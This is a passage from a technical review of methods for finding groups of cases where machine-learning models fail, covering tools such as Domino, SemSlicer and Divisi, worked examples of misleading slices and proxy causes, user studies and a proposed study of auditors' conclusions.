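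To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that resembled it and kept up to 40 that actually fit it. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs. They left out 44 descriptions with fewer than 15 matches, so the results don't cover the rarest groups. The table also shows the results of two alternative checks.

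| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct descriptions, main check | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct when compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Correct with that comparison and a different way of finding matches | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant under all three checks, while PlaneSpot's was significant under none. The tests treated the descriptions as independent, although each person wrote 12 of them, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. Using CLIP to find matching photographs may also have favored Domino, which groups photographs by their CLIP embeddings.

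Researchers had often judged a slice by whether its members shared a description. Johnson and colleagues found almost no link between how many of a slice's photographs fitted a description and whether that description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. People also interpreted the same slice differently. The three people who described each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of these slices, and all three disagreed on 30%.

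Both methods use the model's errors, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with clustering that ignores them. It also predates most of the newer tools, such as HiBug2 and CB-SLICE.

### How a slice of snow photographs can mislead

As the zebra example showed, a slice that leaves out the model's successes can mislead people. It can even suggest a problem where there is none. Suppose a model looks for stop signs in 2,000 photographs and misses 200. Snow appears in 400 of the photographs, and the model misses 40 of those signs. Its error rate is 10% with or without snow, but a slice showing only the 40 misses could suggest that snow is a problem.

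Suppose a model misses the stop sign in 40 of 400 snowy photographs. A method that favours errors might return a slice of 20 of these photographs, including 16 of the misses. Most people would describe the slice as "stop signs in snow", which fits every photograph in it but also fits the other 380, where the model missed only 24 signs. A company that acted on this description might delay using the model in snowy regions for no reason.

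Johnson and colleagues weren't surprised by this fault, because slice-finding methods search for high error and can pick out the failures within an ordinary group. Reading errors by hand carries the same risk. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that people can mistake a feature that successes and failures share for the cause of the failures.

This is a good argument for blind clustering. If the clusters depend only on what the photographs look like, snowy scenes will tend to be grouped together whether or not the model detected the sign. The cluster's error rate would then be about 10%, and nobody would investigate it. However, an auditor can still describe a cluster too broadly. If the model fails in heavy snow at night, "snow" is the wrong description even when the cluster includes all the successes.

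Something similar can happen when experts build slices themselves. In *VISLIX* (2025), an expert studying a car detector used a visual tool to search for cars in snowy weather, then adjusted the search limits to include 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. The published precision and recall imply that the slice had only 3 correct detections. The expert concluded that low visibility and coverings of snow or branches can affect the model. This may be true, but a slice adjusted to include particular failures can't show how often the model fails in snow.

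### Collecting every case that fits

The remedy is to collect every case that fits the description and recalculate the error rate. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a filter for toxic comments makes too many mistakes on comments about Muslims. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The auditor can instead enter "Muslim" into SemSlicer, which turns it into a yes-or-no question about whether a text is related to Muslims. In one version, a large language model answers the question for eight example comments. A smaller and cheaper model then uses these examples to answer the question for every comment in the dataset. The auditor compares the filter's accuracy on the "yes" comments with its overall accuracy.

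An image-reading model could do the same for the stop signs by checking all 2,000 photographs for snow. It would find about 400 snowy photographs with about 40 missed signs, and the auditor could rule out snow as the problem. As with any search result, new photographs would give a fairer test.

The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known. They measured its accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% when both are perfect. The best fully automatic version averaged 72%, and the best version with human editing averaged 76%. Scores varied widely between groups, and the automatic version scored 95% for texts about Black people in one dataset but 30% for comments about men in another. Some of the apparent mistakes were probably errors in the human labels. The researchers checked 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included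 wrongly and judged that 24 did belong.

These imperfect slices were usually good enough to check whether a model did badly on a suspected group. The models under test did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's slices revealed all 7. The one false alarm was for texts about gay people, where the model's accuracy was 70.6% on the true group, slightly above average, but 63.8% on SemSlicer's version. Checking one description on 6,000 comments cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paid human labellers.

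Seeing all the matching cases can also show an auditor that the description doesn't fit their purpose. In a case study with one researcher, SemSlicer's slice for "gender" included many texts that merely used words such as "he" or "she". The researcher realised they were actually interested in power imbalances, and a second search for those gave much more useful slices.

Many descriptions also have no sharp boundary, so *GH-ESD* scores how strongly each case fits a description and checks whether the error rises with the score. For example, if the model missed as many signs in light snow as in a blizzard, snow would be an unlikely explanation.

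### Exact rules and misleading causes

Attribute rules avoid much of this trouble, because a rule already covers every case that fits it. Three experienced data scientists interviewed for *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) particularly valued such rules for explaining a model's behaviour to less technical colleagues.

Rules can still mislead users about the problem. Overlapping rules, such as "married" and "husband", may look like separate findings. A rule can also include a condition that adds almost nothing. Sivaraman and colleagues searched for requests that led language models to give unsafe answers. Both recorded answers were unsafe for 84% of requests that contained words about law enforcement and words about laws, compared with 80% for law enforcement words alone and 52% for words about laws alone. The law enforcement condition therefore explained most of the pattern. Their tool,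 Divisi, lets users switch conditions on and off to check how much each one adds.

A harder problem is that an accurate rule may be based on a proxy for the cause. For example, if a diagnostic model does badly on images from portable scanners, and one ward uses these scanners for most of its patients, the rule may be based on the ward instead of the scanner.

| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
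| --- | --- | --- |
| Ward 7 | 120 errors in 400 cases (30%) | 10 errors in 100 cases (10%) |
| Other wards | 60 errors in 200 cases (30%) | 930 errors in 9,300 cases (10%) |

If the records include the ward but not the scanner, a search will correctly find that ward 7 has an error rate of 26%, compared with 10.4% elsewhere. That is enough to decide whose predictions to recheck, as long as the scanners stay where they are. But retraining staff on ward 7 would not help, and the 200 patients scanned with portable machines elsewhere would get no extra checks. Once somebody adds the scanner type to the records, the table shows that the ward makes no difference.

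Even then, the failures might be due to the patients' illness rather than the scanner, since portable scanners are used for patients too ill to move. To find out, a hospital could compare equally ill patients scanned on portable and fixed scanners or, where this is safe, scan the same patients on both.

The same caution applies to slices and decision trees. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces a tree method, Barlow, and uses it to study an object-recognition model. The model failed on 31% of all purse photographs and on 42% of those in which a feature associated with buckles was weak. The paper describes this as a correlation. A direct test would be to hide the buckles in photographs the model had classified correctly and see whether it started to fail.

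### User studies of rules and trees

One study, using H-DivExplorer's predecessor DivExplorer, did check whether people reached the right answer from a list of rules. The researchers changed the outcome in the COMPAS training data to "reoffended" for everyone over 45 charged with a misdemeanour, then trained a model on the altered data. They asked 35 computer science undergraduates to pick the five groups most affected by the model's errors.

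Of the students who received DivExplorer's results, 89% picked either the altered group or one of its two conditions, compared with 20% of those who saw only a sample of correct and incorrect predictions. Most of those who received Slice Finder's results found only part of the answer, because Slice Finder had stopped at the broader groups. Each version of the task had only about nine students, and the planted failure depended on two recorded attributes. The 89% isn't comparable with the 73% for Domino, because the students mainly had to choose from rules they were shown, while people in the Domino test had to write their own descriptions.

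Other studies show more clearly how people work with rules but don't measure whether people's conclusions are right. Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists use Divisi for about an hour each. One task was to find where a model wrongly predicted airline passengers' satisfaction. All 13 quickly found patterns in the errors, and eight noticed that the model was often wrong about passengers outside the airline's loyalty scheme. Five wondered whether some of the attributes in the rules reflected chance or misleading correlations. Three had previously used clustering to find groups but found it cumbersome to work out what each cluster contained.

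Divisi also has a map that shows which errors the chosen rules cover. Six of the nine people who used it dropped rules that covered nearly the same cases, and one realised that the selected rules missed many of the errors. This suggests that a good display can reduce the problem of overlapping rules. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody scored the participants' conclusions.

Singla and colleagues showed Barlow's trees to 14 machine-learning practitioners. The participants first had to work out what the image features in the trees represented. All of them could describe the features in at least one of the two trees they saw, and ten could describe them in both. They also suggested remedies, such as collecting more varied photographs, but the researchers didn't test whether the explanations were correct. *iSEA* (2022), a rule-based tool for text models, gives users more help by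 showing the size of each group and a p-value. The p-value is reliable only if it is corrected for the number of rules tried.

### What later studies measured

User studies of newer tools have mostly measured preference, trust or how well a description fits the errors. All four participants in a study by Chen and colleagues preferred HiBug2 to its predecessor. *CLEAR* (2025) presents a tool for analysing language models' errors and reports whether users said they trusted the tool's output and felt confident in their understanding of the model, but a misleading slice could also score well on both measures.

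In *ProbeLLM* (2026), people compared machine-written descriptions of failures with representative examples from each cluster. This comparison can reveal a description that doesn't fit the failures, but not one that fits both the failures and many successes, as in the snow example.

Language models that write the descriptions can also group the errors badly. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared their groupings with reference groupings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On real errors, the language models scored between 0.07 and 0.17, depending on the model and method, while four standard clustering methods scored 0.05 or less. The best score on artificial data was 0.83, so scores on artificial errors are a poor guide to scores on real ones. The test used older models, such as GPT-4o, and current ones may do better.

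### A study of auditors' conclusions

No published study appears to have given rules to some auditors and slices to others for the same failures, then checked their conclusions. Such a study could use the same mix of planted failures in chest X-rays as the test proposed earlier for the methods. It would also include a model with no unusual groups, to measure how often each kind of output leads people to report a problem that isn't there.

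The researchers would randomly assign doctors and developers to see rules, blind clusters, error-driven slices or a random sample of cases. Half of each group would also have a tool for collecting every case that fits a description. Participants would describe each failure, estimate its error rate and say what they thought caused it.

People who didn't know which output a participant had seen would then find all the cases in new data that matched the participant's description. The researchers would score how much worse the model did on those cases, how much of the planted failure the description covered, and how close the estimated error rate was to the true one. To test the explanations, the researchers would make some recorded attributes proxies for a cause they could change directly, such as a mark added to the images.

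The study would have to be larger than the existing ones. It would need about 64 independent descriptions for each kind of output to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between PlaneSpot's 49% and Domino's 73%, and more if the same people described several groups. If rules led to more correct conclusions only among people without the checking tool, auditors could use either kind of output as long as they checked every description. If the difference remained among people with the tool, the kind of output would matter even when auditors checked their descriptions.
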